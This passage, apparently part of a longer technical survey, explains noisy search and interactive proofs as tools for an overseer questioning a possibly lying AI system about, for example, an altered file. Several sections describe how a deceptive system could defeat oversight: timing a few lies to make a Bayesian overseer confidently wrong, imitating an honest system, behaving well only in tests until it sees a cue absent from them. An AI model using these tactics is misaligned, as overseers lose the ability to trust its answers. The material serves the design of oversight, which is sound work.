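The first "yes" changes the weights of items 1 and 2 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and those of items 3 and 4 to 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The four weights now add up to 0.5, so rescaling them to sum to 1 doubles each. At p = 0.2, each contradiction makes an item four times less likely relative to the items that fit the answer. The final weights therefore depend only on how many contradictions each item has, which is one for items 1 and 3 and two for items 2 and 4. A limit of one lie would have eliminated items 2 and 4, but here each still has a one-in-ten chance of being the truth, and the questioner keeps asking.

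### What random errors cost

When a question splits the weight in half, a true answer multiplies the weight of the right item by 2(1 − p) and a false one multiplies it by 2p. At p = 0.2 these factors are 1.6 and 0.4. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the weight rises by 0.68 four times out of five and falls by 1.32 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.28. In general the average gain is

I(p) = 1 − H(p) = 1 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

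which is the number of bits of information in each answer. The right item has to climb from 1/N to nearly 1, a rise of log N, so the search takes about log N / I(p) questions. For a million items, that is 38 questions at 10% errors, 72 at 20% and 686 at 40%.

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) shows that any search method that succeeds with probability 1 − δ must, with almost that same probability, ask at least nearly log N / I(p) questions.

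If some items are more likely than others, the questioner starts with unequal weights, and the entropy of those weights replaces log N. In the earlier example, where the altered file was probably one of 128 recent ones, the entropy was 12 bits instead of 15. With 20% errors, the search then takes about 43 questions instead of 54.

The accepted risk δ adds a further term. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact leading terms of the average cost for comparison questions:

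(1 − δ) log N / I(p) + 2 log(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p)).

The added term accounts for the questions used to check the result. Each repetition of a comparison multiplies the odds in favor of the correct result by (1 − p)/p if the answer is true and divides them by the same factor if it is false, so the logarithm of the odds grows by (1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p) on average. The factor of 2 is there because the questioner must confirm both ends of the item's interval. At p = 0.2, searching a million items takes about 82 questions with a 1% risk of error and about 105 with a risk of one in a million.

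The factor 1 − δ arises because a questioner who is allowed to be wrong 10% of the time can give up immediately in nearly a tenth of the searches, which lowers the average number of questions by almost a tenth. Gretta and Price named their version of this trick SillyBayesianScreeningSearch.

### A rediscovery and its repair

Burnashev and Zigangirov had already shown in a 1974 Russian paper that log N / I(p) questions plus a term for confidence are enough on average. Ben Or and Hassidim (2008), in *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning*, rediscovered essentially the same algorithm, probably without knowing of the earlier work. They needed it because the quantum search they were studying sometimes returns a wrong position.

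Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, found two gaps in the proof that Ben Or and Hassidim published at a conference later in 2008. The proof calculated the average number of questions by dividing the information needed by the average gain per question, a step that needs its own justification. It also treated the answers to all questions about points on one side of the target as independent coin tosses. But the method chooses each point based on earlier answers, so selecting answers by which side of the target the point is on partly selects them by whether earlier answers were wrong.

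Their repair tracks the weight of the right item before rescaling. Each answer multiplies that weight by 1 − p or by p, whatever the question was, so the changes are independent, and Wald's identity, a standard theorem, then justifies the division. Comparison questions cause a further difficulty because a single item may hold too much weight for any comparison to split the total evenly. The repaired method repeats one comparison a number of times fixed in advance, sets that item aside, and moves on. At the end, it searches the short list of items set aside.

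### Chosen errors cost the same, up to a point

When the fraction of lies r is at most (3 − √5)/4, about 19%, a long search takes log N / (1 − H(r)) questions whether the errors are chosen or random. Above that, the information in each answer, in bits, falls linearly to zero at r = 1/3 when errors are chosen, according to a formula by Berlekamp and Zigangirov that Ruzomberka and colleagues give. The table gives the resulting number of questions for a million items. These figures include only the leading terms for long searches, and those for random errors omit the confidence term.

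| Share of false answers | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 38 |
| 20% | 72 | 72 |
| 25% | 106 | 115 |
| 30% | 168 | 287 |
| 32% | 208 | 718 |
| 40% | 686 | no number is enough |

Random errors never require many more questions than chosen ones. In a long search, the share of random errors rarely strays far from p, the probability that any one answer is wrong, so a questioner who prepares for a cap slightly above p is almost always safe. Dereniowski and colleagues use this approach in their 2018 paper on searching graphs to derive a result for random errors from one for chosen errors. More surprisingly, the answerer gains nothing by choosing the errors when their share is below 19%. In that range, the number of questions needed depends on how many patterns of errors the questioner has to tell apart, and a cap at a given share permits roughly as many patterns as random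 errors at the same rate are likely to produce. The answerer can gain from protecting a few items only at higher shares.

Random errors also remove the advantage of hearing each answer before asking the next question. Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback does not raise the capacity of a noisy channel, so a long search using a fixed list of membership questions also needs only about log N / I(p) of them. If the errors are chosen, however, fixing the questions in advance lowers the share of lies the search can tolerate.

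### Eleven lies against 2,100 errors

Suppose an AI system may have altered one of 1,000 files. The overseer asks it about each file 21 times and accepts the majority answer. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 2,100 of the 21,000 answers will be false, but they will be spread across so many files that the chance of even one wrong majority is about 0.14%. A system that chooses when to lie can make the majority wrong for the altered file with only 11 false answers, about 0.05% of the total.

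When 40% of answers are wrong, repeating each question helps if the errors are random but can make the results worse if they are chosen. With random errors and five repetitions, the majority answer is wrong in 32% of cases, and more repetitions reduce this further. Once the error rate is below one third, the questioner can use a strategy designed for chosen lies. An answerer who chooses when to lie, and may do so in 40% of all answers, has an average of two lies per group of five. Three lies are enough to reverse a majority, so by leaving some groups alone, the answerer can reverse two thirds of them. Repetition then raises the share of wrong results from 40% to 67%.

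The questioner may want to know a property of the whole set of files rather than find one file. If the errors are random, repeating questions always works, and it multiplies their number by at most a logarithmic factor. Gu, Li and Xu (2026), in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, study when this factor is unavoidable. If each question concerns a single file, finding out whether the system altered any of n files takes a number of questions proportional to n, as it would without errors. Finding out whether it altered an odd number of them takes about n log n, because a single wrong verdict reverses the result. Gu and colleagues prove a lower bound for every yes-or-no property. If, averaged over all possible inputs, there are m files that would each reverse the answer if changed alone, the questioner needs at least a constant times m log m questions.

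### A confident wrong result

The weights are correct probabilities only if the errors are random. Suppose again that there are four items, p is 0.2, and the questioner stops at 99%, but the answerer now chooses when to lie. The correct item is 4. The answerer says "no" to "Is it 1 or 2?", which is true, and then "yes" to "Is it 1 or 3?", which is a lie. Item 3 now has a weight of 0.64. The questioner asks "Is it 3?" three times, and the answerer lies each time, raising the weight to 0.88, 0.97 and then 0.991, so the search ends on the wrong item after five questions.

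Four lies in five answers are far more than 20%, but the share of lies over a whole session can still be 20%. Suppose the overseer runs four such searches in one session, each taking five questions, and the answerer tells the truth throughout the other three. The session then contains four lies in 20 answers. That is exactly the 20% the overseer assumed, so the overseer would have had no reason to doubt p, even though the assumption that errors are independent had failed.

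An overseer who trusts the system more is easier to mislead. At p = 0.2, one answer changes the odds between two candidates by a factor of 4, so it takes seven lies to move the overseer from 99% confidence in the right candidate to 99% confidence in the wrong one. At p = 0.01, one answer changes the odds by a factor of 99, and two lies are enough. A low p shortens the search because each answer changes the odds more, which also makes each lie more damaging.

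The weights can still be useful against chosen lies if the questioner makes each contradiction count for less. In the comparison strategy of Dereniowski and colleagues, a contradiction divides an item's weight by (1 − r)/(2r), half the factor given by Bayes' rule for random errors at the same rate. At r = 0.2 that is 2 instead of 4. As r approaches one third, the factor falls to 1, at which point a contradiction no longer changes the weight. This caution requires many more questions. For a million items at r = 0.2, their bound is about 345 questions, while the strategy of trusted and discarded answers needs 103.

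### Between random and chosen

Dereniowski and colleagues place the prefix cap, which limits the fraction of lies among the answers given so far, between the models of chosen and random errors. The answerer still chooses its lies, but it can't use most of them early.

Errors can also be random but more frequent when the question is harder. A laboratory looking for the dose that kills half of a population learns little from testing a dose near the right one, because the result is almost a coin toss. Karp and Kleinberg introduced a model of this kind, in which the questioner accepts any item close enough to the target. The ordinary Bayesian method may then move among several nearly correct items without concentrating its weight on one. Gretta and Price found that a predictable share of its questions are still about items near the target. Their algorithm sorts the items the method asked about,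 picks a few at even intervals from that list, and runs a cruder search among them.

In Gretta and Price's experiments with a billion items, ordinary halving with each question repeated took 2.3 times as many questions as their method. Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms are better than repetition in theory, but Gretta and Price estimate that neither is better in practice until the list has more than 10^(10^11) items.

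The errors may also depend on one another. Xu (2026), in *Local Search with Correlated Randomness*, starts from independent errors at a fixed rate and takes the probability P that they would give to any opening sequence of right and wrong answers. The actual errors may follow any pattern, provided that every opening sequence has a probability of at most

D × P^s,

where s is at most 1 and D is at least 1. If both are 1, only independent errors satisfy the cap. A smaller s or a larger D leaves more room for correlation.

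The cap applies only to the sequence as a whole, so it guarantees nothing about the next answer. With a base error rate of 10%, s = 0.93 and D = 1, for example, about 2,900 ordinary answers may be followed by ten that are certain to be wrong. The early answers are unpredictable enough to keep the whole sequence within the cap despite the predictable run, much as true answers allow for later lies under a prefix cap.

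Xu's questioner walks up and down a tree of intervals. At each interval it checks whether the target is inside and asks which half contains it, then moves down if the check succeeds and back up if it fails. When it reaches a single item it keeps checking, for longer if the item is deeper in the tree or the accepted risk is smaller. Xu proves that this keeps the chance of a wrong result below any chosen level if s is at or above a threshold, which is about 0.92 for a base error rate of 10%. At the threshold, the bound on the number of questions grows with the cube of the item's depth, but if s is above the threshold by a fixed margin, the bound grows only in proportion to the depth. Xu leaves open whether a smaller s would also work.

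Restarting the search does not restore the guarantee, because an overseer who becomes suspicious during a run of wrong answers and starts again is still in the same run. The next answer may be just as certain to be false.

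## Can questioning work when nothing limits the lies?

Every strategy so far has relied on a limit on the number of lies, their share of the answers or the rate of random errors. If the answerer may lie as often as it likes, no sequence of questions can guarantee the truth. The overseer must then rely on something besides the answers, such as a reason for the answerer not to lie, or something the answerer can't remember or work out.

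### Playing the part of an honest system

Suppose an AI system has altered file B but answers every question exactly as an honest system would if it had altered file A. The overseer starts with nothing to distinguish this system from the honest one, so the first question is the same in both cases, and so is the answer. The overseer chooses each later question based on the answers so far, so the later questions and answers are the same too. However long the session lasts, both cases produce the same record, and the overseer must draw the same conclusion from it, which is wrong in one of the two cases.

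Choosing questions at random doesn't help, because the records still match however the coin tosses land. If the overseer correctly names A in 95% of sessions with an honest system that altered A, they also wrongly name A in 95% of sessions with the liar that altered B. Asking about honesty fails for the same reason. An honest system would answer "no" to "Have you lied to me?", so the liar does too.

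A limit on lies prevents this because the answerer has to lie every time a question separates A from B.

Training a system to be truthful runs into the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains a version posed by the Alignment Research Center. An AI guards a diamond, and its developers train a second component, the reporter, to report whether the diamond is still there. They reward the reporter when its answer matches the verdict of human judges. A "direct translator" reports the guarding AI's information about the diamond, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers and earn the same score if the judges are right about every training example, but the human simulator scores better if the judges make even one mistake.

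The argument assumes that the answerer can work out what an honest system would say in the false case, and that it gains by saying it. An overseer can try to undermine either assumption.

### A constant liar is easy to question

The constant liar of many logic puzzles is as informative as an honest speaker, because the questioner can reverse each answer. Twenty questions are still enough to find one item among a million. In the formula for random errors, an answer carries one full bit of information if it is always right or always wrong, and none if it is wrong half the time.

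If the questioner doesn't know whether the speaker always lies or always tells the truth, they can find out with one extra question, such as "Is two plus two four?" They can also avoid the extra question by asking, "If I asked you whether the item is in S, would you say yes?" Suppose the item is in S. A truthful speaker says "yes". A constant liar would say "no" if asked directly, so the true answer to the questioner's question is "no", and the liar says "yes". If the item is not in S, both say "no".

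These tricks work because the puzzle's rules force the liar to answer falsely every time, which is as strict a limit as forbidding lies altogether. A liar who is free to choose would tell the truth about two plus two and lie afterwards.

### Hidden checks with a penalty

Suppose the overseer can have any answer checked by a trusted expert but can't afford to check them all. The overseer checks each answer with probability c, and the answerer can't tell in advance which ones. A lie that escapes is worth g to the answerer. A lie that the expert exposes is worth nothing and brings a penalty L. On average a lie gains the answerer (1 − c)g − cL, so lying does not pay if

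c > g/(g + L).

If the penalty is nine times the gain, the overseer has to check slightly more than 10% of the answers. If it is 99 times the gain, slightly more than 1% is enough.

A search strategy that withstands a few lies makes the same checks more effective, because the answerer must lie several times to gain anything. For example, the 125-question search for one item among a million withstands five lies, so the answerer needs at least six to mislead it. If the overseer checks 4% of the answers, all six go undetected with probability 0.96^6, or 78%. Provided that the answerer loses the whole gain if one lie is exposed, the penalty has to be only 3.6 times the gain. If a single lie were enough to mislead the search, the penalty would have to be 24 times the gain. These checks require about five consultations with the expert, whereas finding the item from the expert's answers alone would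 take twenty.

This works only if the answerer cares about the penalty, expects the overseer to impose it and weighs the odds sensibly. The answerer must also be unable to guess which answers the overseer will check, or it can lie in all the others. With an AI system, it may be unclear what would count as a penalty.

### Hiding which task is real

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, therefore ask what an overseer can achieve without any penalty. In their model, an AI system is either aligned or misaligned, and the overseer doesn't know which. In each task the system can take a good action or a bad one. In questioning, the good action would be a true answer. The overseer gains G from a good action in real use and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned system gains R from a bad action in real use and loses 1 from a good one. Before deciding whether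 to use the system, the overseer runs N tests that look exactly like the real task. Actions in a test have no payoff in themselves, and a system the overseer never uses gets 0.

If the system can recognise the tests, they are worthless, because a misaligned system behaves well in all of them and badly afterwards. So the overseer erases its memory after each task, or gives each task to a separate copy. The system then can't tell whether it is facing the first test, the last test or the real task, and all it can choose is a single probability p of taking the good action each time. Suppose the overseer uses the system only if it takes the good action in every test. A misaligned system passes with probability p^N, so its average payoff is

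p^N × (R − (R + 1)p).

This is largest when p = NR/((N + 1)(R + 1)). A higher p would make the system more likely to pass but less likely to take the bad action in the one task that counts. The table shows how often a misaligned system passes every test if it chooses this p.

| Value of a bad action (R) | 1 test | 10 tests | 50 tests | 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.04% | almost never | almost never |
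| 9 | 45% | 13% | 0.2% | almost never |
| 99 | 50% | 35% | 22% | 0.2% |

However many tests are run, p stays below R/(R + 1), because above that level real use would have negative value for the system. Enough tests will therefore almost certainly expose it. But a system with much to gain from one bad action can behave well nearly all the time and still benefit from real use, so catching it takes many more than R tests.

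The earlier argument still holds, since a misaligned system could take the good action every time, and the overseer could not tell it from an aligned one. It would then also take the good action in real use, so the overseer would have nothing to fear from it.

If R is greater than 1/G, the overseer can do better than by screening out misaligned systems. With R = 9, they can announce that they will use any system that behaves well in slightly less than 90% of a large number of tests. A misaligned system then behaves well just often enough to pass, and does the same in real use. With G = 1, even this system is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the overseer. This works only if the overseer is bound by the announcement. A system that behaves this well is worth using regardless of its test results, and if it expects the overseer to reason that way, it has no reason to behave well.

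Chen and colleagues also let the system pick up clues about whether it is in a test. Screening still works if every clue that can appear in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability. To gain anything, the system must sometimes act badly after at least one clue, and with enough tests the overseer will see what it does after that clue. The method fails if even one of these clues never appears in tests. For example, if the tests never include a working bank account, the system can behave well until it sees one.

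An overseer can keep a system with a full memory uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, a misaligned system does best to act badly at once, and the overseer catches it 99 times out of 100. In the remaining case, the overseer has to use the system without testing it. Chen and colleagues prove that tests are useless here if the overseer can back out of using the system. A misaligned system that reaches the last possible task knows that the task is real and acts badly. An overseer who foresees this will use the system at that point only if they already trusted it enough to use it without tests.

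Both versions assume that the system understands the rules and pursues its own payoff. The overseer must also simulate the task convincingly and judge every test correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be harder for the most economically valuable tasks.

### Questionnaires too complex to fake

*Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) presents a model that relies on the liar's limited reasoning, not on incentives. An examiner wants to accept applicants with certain profiles and can't verify any answer. Honest applicants tell the truth, while a liar wants to be accepted whatever their real profile. The liar doesn't know which sets of answers the examiner accepts, but notices some of the rules they all obey. A liar of rank 0 notices only rules with no conditions, such as "everyone accepted says no to question 4". A liar of rank d also notices rules with up to d conditions.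 The rule "anyone accepted who says no to question 1 says yes to question 3" has one condition. The liar then picks at random among the sets of answers that break none of the rules they noticed.

Suppose the examiner wants scholars interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If the examiner asks about each field directly, an acceptable reply has at least two "yes" answers. A rank 1 liar can infer that a "no" for one field requires a "yes" for the other two, which is enough to succeed every time. The examiner does better by asking about three books, each familiar only to scholars interested in a different pair of fields. An acceptable scholar knows either all three books or exactly one. No single answer now implies anything about another, so a rank 1 liar picks among all eight possible replies, four of which are acceptable.

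Seven questions reduce the liar's chance of giving an acceptable reply from 1/2 to 1/3. Four questions each ask about one of the four acceptable profiles, and the other three each ask about a pair. A liar who says "yes" to one of the first four knows how to answer the rest. But a rank 1 liar can also say "no" to all four without noticing that this breaks any rule, and then any answers to the last three seem allowed. The liar therefore picks among 4 + 8 = 12 replies, of which only four are acceptable.

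More acceptable profiles allow far more questions of this kind. With ten profiles, the examiner can ask 126 questions where no single answer implies another, so a rank 1 liar succeeds with probability at most 10/2^126. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for any fixed rank, the liar's chance of success falls double-exponentially as the number of profiles grows. But carelessly adding questions can help the liar. In one of their examples, a fourth question raises the liar's chance from 3/4 to 4/5.

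A liar whose rank is one less than the number of acceptable profiles always succeeds. The model also assumes that the liar can't choose an acceptable profile and work out how a person with that profile would answer. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that a liar who could do so would probably succeed. The liar in the indistinguishability argument does choose answers this way. An AI system that knows the three books can decide to answer as a legal economist, say "yes" to the book on law and economics and "no" to the other two, and pass.

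### An answerer that can't see the other questions

If the overseer puts each question to a fresh copy of the system that sees nothing else, the answer can depend only on the question. The answers then form a fixed function P, as if the system had filled in a table before the session began. They may still be the answers an honest system would give if something false were true. But if the overseer can disguise the questions that matter, the system can no longer save its lies for them.

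Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, found such a disguise, called self-correction, for several kinds of calculation. It relies on a known relation between the right answers. Suppose the overseer wants f(x), and f is a function for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), with all arithmetic modulo some fixed number. Then

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

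The overseer picks r at random, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. If every r is equally likely, every value of x + r is equally likely too, so neither question on its own reveals anything about x.

For example, let f(x) be 17x modulo 101. The true value of f(5) is 85, but the system answers 12. With r = 59, the overseer asks one copy for f(64) and another for f(59). If both answer correctly, they give 78 and 94, and the difference is −16, which is 85 modulo 101.

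If P is wrong for a fraction ε of all inputs, each of the two answers is false with probability ε, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε. This holds whichever inputs the system chose to lie about, because the randomness comes from the overseer. The overseer repeats the procedure t times with new values of r and takes the most common result. As long as ε is below 1/4, that result is wrong with probability at most

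e^(−2t(1/2 − 2ε)²),

and usually much less. With lies on 5% of inputs and eleven repetitions, which take 22 questions, the exact calculation gives at most 0.03%.

The overseer also needs to know that ε is small. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes two tests for this. The first checks whether P(x₁ + x₂) equals P(x₁) + P(x₂) for random x₁ and x₂. A system that multiplies by 18 instead of 17 throughout would pass, and self-correction would then confirm its false answers. The second test catches this error by checking whether P(z + 1) exceeds P(z) by 17 for random z. It works because the overseer already knows one value of the function, f(1) = 17.

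Warmbrand gives the example of multiplication modulo a fixed number, where both factors can vary. To be 99% confident of catching a system that is wrong on at least a sixteenth of all inputs, the overseer needs about 6,900 rounds of the first test and 190 of the second. Each correction afterwards takes about 55 rounds of four questions. A system with a memory could pass the tests honestly and lie afterwards, but a fresh copy can't tell a test question from a disguised question, because both are random.

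Feigenbaum et al. call a function "random-self-reducible" if its value at one input can be worked out efficiently from its values at random inputs. Warmbrand's examples include integer multiplication, modular exponentiation and matrix multiplication over a finite field.

### Questions whose honest answer a liar doesn't know

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted answerer convinces a questioner with limited computing power that a claim is true. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, show that the conversation can help only if the questioner makes random choices. Otherwise, the answerer could predict every question, write out the whole conversation in advance and hand it over as an ordinary proof.

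Arora and Barak illustrate this with someone who claims they can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. A friend pours the two drinks into unmarked cups, in an order decided by a coin toss, and asks which is which. A person who can't taste the difference has a one-in-two chance of guessing right each time, so is very unlikely to be right fifty times in a row.

The same idea works for graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. An AI system claims that graphs G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic, and the overseer tests the claim as follows:

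1. Secretly choose G₁ or G₂ by tossing a coin.
2. Rename its points at random and send the resulting graph H to the system.
3. Ask which of the two graphs H came from.
4. Repeat with new random choices, and reject the claim if the system ever answers wrongly.

Suppose G₁ is a chain of four points and G₂ is a star, with one point joined to the other three. The system can always tell which one H came from, because only the star has a point with three lines. But if both graphs are chains that differ only in the names of their points, H is equally likely to have come from either, so the system can only guess. The probability that it guesses right in all t rounds is 2^−t, which is less than one in a million for t = 20.

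The indistinguishability argument fails here. To imitate an honest system whose graphs differ, the liar would have to say which graph the overseer chose, and it has no way to find out. More computing power wouldn't help, because H doesn't contain that information.

The system can still refuse to cooperate, for example by answering at random when the graphs differ. The overseer then learns nothing but doesn't accept a false claim. If the graphs are isomorphic, the system can prove it by showing how to rename the points. The overseer can therefore ask for a proof either way and treat a failure to give one as a refusal.

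The overseer's choices don't have to be secret. In another protocol that Arora and Barak describe, the system has to show that a set is large. Suppose the two graphs each have n points and no symmetries, so each has n! renamed versions. If the graphs aren't isomorphic, there are 2 × n! versions in total, but if they are, there are only n!. The overseer announces a random rule that assigns a code to every graph, along with a random target code. The system has to produce a renamed version with that code and show how it obtained it. It succeeds noticeably more often when there are twice as many versions to choose from, so the overseer repeats the challenge and counts the successes. The system sees the rule and the target only after they are fixed, and it can't change how many versions exist.

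Blum and Kannan used interactive proofs to check computer programs, treating the program as the answerer. If a program wrongly reports that two graphs are not isomorphic, k rounds of the coin-toss test miss the error with probability at most 2^−k. Passing the test confirms the answer for those two graphs but does not show that the program is correct in general.

### Checking a sum too long to compute

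The sum-check protocol extends this to calculations far beyond the overseer's reach. The system claims to know the total of a polynomial f over all combinations of 0 and 1 for its m variables. With 40 variables there are about a trillion terms. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and f has degree at most d in each variable. Lecture notes on the protocol, MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), set out these steps:

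1. The system leaves the first variable open, adds up f over all the others, and sends the result, a polynomial s₁ in one variable.
2. The overseer checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed total, then picks a random number t₁ and announces it.
3. The system now has to show that the total of f with its first variable fixed at t₁ is s₁(t₁). It does so in the same way, sending a polynomial s₂ in the second variable, and so on.
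4. When random numbers have replaced all the variables, the overseer calculates f(t₁, ..., tₘ) and compares it with the system's last claim.

Take f = x₁ + x₂ modulo 101, with each variable set to 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but the system claims 5. The correct polynomial for step 1 is 2x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 3 = 4, which would expose the lie, so the system sends 3x + 1, whose values add up to 1 + 4 = 5. The overseer picks t₁ = 20. This commits the system to a total of 3(20) + 1 = 61 for the second round, where the true total is 20 + 21 = 41. The system sends 21x + 20, which passes the check because 20 + 41 = 61. The overseer picks t₂ = 50. The system's polynomial gives 1,070, which is 60 modulo 101, but f(20, 50) is 70, so the overseer rejects the claim.

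A false total forces the system to send a false polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The overseer's random number is one of these points with probability at most d/p, where p is the prime. Otherwise, the system must defend a new false claim. Over m rounds, its chance of escaping detection is therefore at most md/p, which is 2/101 in the example. For 40 variables, degree 3 and a prime 128 bits long, it is less than one in 10^36.

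Many other problems can be written as such a sum. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y), which is 1 when the statement holds and 0 otherwise. Adding up a logical formula's polynomial over all combinations of 0s and 1s counts the formula's solutions, so the system can prove that there are none by proving that the total is zero.

A more elaborate version of the protocol proves the theorem IP = PSPACE, which states that two classes of yes-or-no problems are the same. IP contains the problems for which an interactive proof can establish a "yes" to a questioner whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out whether the first player can force a win in a game of true-or-false choices with a fixed number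 of turns. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of any PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem, so the system can prove whichever answer is true and has almost no chance of convincing the questioner of the false one.

The answerer does most of the computation, since in the basic protocol it has to add up all the terms. According to MIT's notes, the original proof of the theorem may need exponentially more time than the calculation it verifies. GKR, a later protocol built from sum-checks, keeps the answerer's running time polynomial in the time of the original calculation for a large class of computations.

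### Why most questions to an AI lack this structure

An interactive proof needs an exact claim about data that the overseer has in full, because the overseer must be able to rename the points of the graph or evaluate the polynomial at the last random point. Questions like "Did you alter a file?" and "Will this plan hurt anyone?" come with no formula to evaluate. Self-correction doesn't apply to such questions either, because nobody knows how to replace "Is this drug safe?" with random questions whose answers combine into the answer to the original. Debate, in which a second AI system argues against the first, is one attempt to get a comparable guarantee for a wider range of questions.

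Some questions about an AI system do have the right structure. A neural network's output is the result of a long calculation, so its operator could prove that a particular network produced a particular output from a given input. One obstacle is that such calculations normally use rounded numbers, while the standard sum-check protocol requires exact arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, extends the protocol to totals that are only approximately right. The protection gets stronger as the error in the claimed total grows relative to the tolerance the overseer allows. Even so, a proof of this kind would show only that the network produced the sentence "I altered no files", not that the sentence is true.

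To check the sentence itself, the overseer would need a question about the system's knowledge that a liar couldn't work out the honest answer to. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an employer who suspects that a Chinese translator is making up translations. The employer plays the translator a recording in Japanese without saying so. A competent translator says they don't understand it, while a fraud makes up a translation as fluently as before.

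One proposal from the Alignment Research Center applies this to the reporter that answers questions about the diamond. The developers change the guarding AI so that it reasons in quite different terms, then check whether the reporter becomes confused. A direct translator should become confused because it depends on how the guarding AI reasons, but a human simulator ignores that reasoning and answers as before. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Center's report examines about a dozen strategies for obtaining a direct translator and finds none entirely satisfactory.

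## Does a second answerer help?

A single answerer with no limit on its lies can always imitate an honest one. With several answerers, the overseer can rely on a limit on the number of liars instead of the number of lies. If more than half are honest, the overseer can find one to trust by asking them a few questions about one another. With only two, one honest answerer is enough if it can point to a lie that the overseer can check.

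### Finding an honest answerer

*Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences* (Wildon, 2009) studies a room of n people, each either a knight or a spy. Knights always tell the truth, and spies may lie or tell the truth as they choose. Everyone in the room knows who is who. The questioner knows only that knights outnumber spies, and may ask any person whether any other person is a spy.

Without that majority, the questioner may learn nothing. Suppose there are three knights and three spies, and each group vouches for its own members and accuses the other group. The answers would be the same if the two groups swapped roles. If there were a fourth knight, the questioner would know that the larger group was the knights.

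When knights do outnumber spies, the questioner can ask everyone about one person and accept the majority verdict. A quicker method, which Wildon (2014), in *Searching for knights and spies*, calls the Binary Knight Hunt, relies on two facts. Anyone who vouches for a spy is a spy, and if one person accuses another, at least one of the two is a spy. Suppose an overseer has seven AI systems, of which at most three are dishonest:

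1. Ask system 1 about system 2, system 3 about system 4, and system 5 about system 6. Suppose all three answers are favourable.
2. Ask system 2 about system 4.
3. If system 2 vouches for system 4, then system 4 is honest. Otherwise systems 2 and 3, which vouched for it, would be dishonest too, and so would system 1, which vouched for system 2. That would make four.
4. If system 2 accuses system 4, one of them is dishonest, and so is the system that vouched for it. At most one of systems 5, 6 and 7 can then be dishonest. System 6 must be honest, because otherwise system 5 would be dishonest as well.

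If a system makes an accusation in step 1, the overseer sets aside both systems in that pair and continues with the rest. With or without an accusation, four questions are enough to find an honest system. The overseer can then ask that system the twenty questions of an ordinary search, finding one altered file among a million in 24 questions in total, whatever the dishonest systems say.

In general, with at most s spies, the questioner needs 2s − B(s) questions to be sure of finding a knight, where B(s) is the number of 1s in s written in binary. This number doesn't depend on how many people are in the room. With 100 people and at most ten spies, finding a knight takes 18 questions, finding a spy or proving that there are none takes 100 questions, and identifying everyone takes 109. If the questioner uses Wildon's strategy, the spies can force all 109 questions by always telling the truth.

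These methods assume that each system knows which of the others are honest, but AI systems may not know this. The overseer can avoid this assumption by asking all seven systems all twenty questions and accepting the majority answers, which takes 140 questions. Most of the systems must still be honest, and adding copies of one system does little to ensure that, because if one copy would lie about the altered file, the others probably would too.

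### Polling different models

Models from different companies might seem to offer more independent opinions. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each member is right more than half the time and the members' errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, the group is worth fewer votes than it has members. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the number of independent votes as

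N / (1 + (N − 1)c),

where N is the number of voters and c is the average correlation between the errors of any two. Repeated attempts by one model at the same problem tend to go wrong in the same way. At c = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt did not solve the problem in competition mathematics.

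Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. An overseer who picks the most accurate models therefore tends to get models whose errors are less independent.

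*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and that no way of weighting them could raise that to three. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A model's confidence may not help detect shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, although the sample was too small to rule out coincidence.

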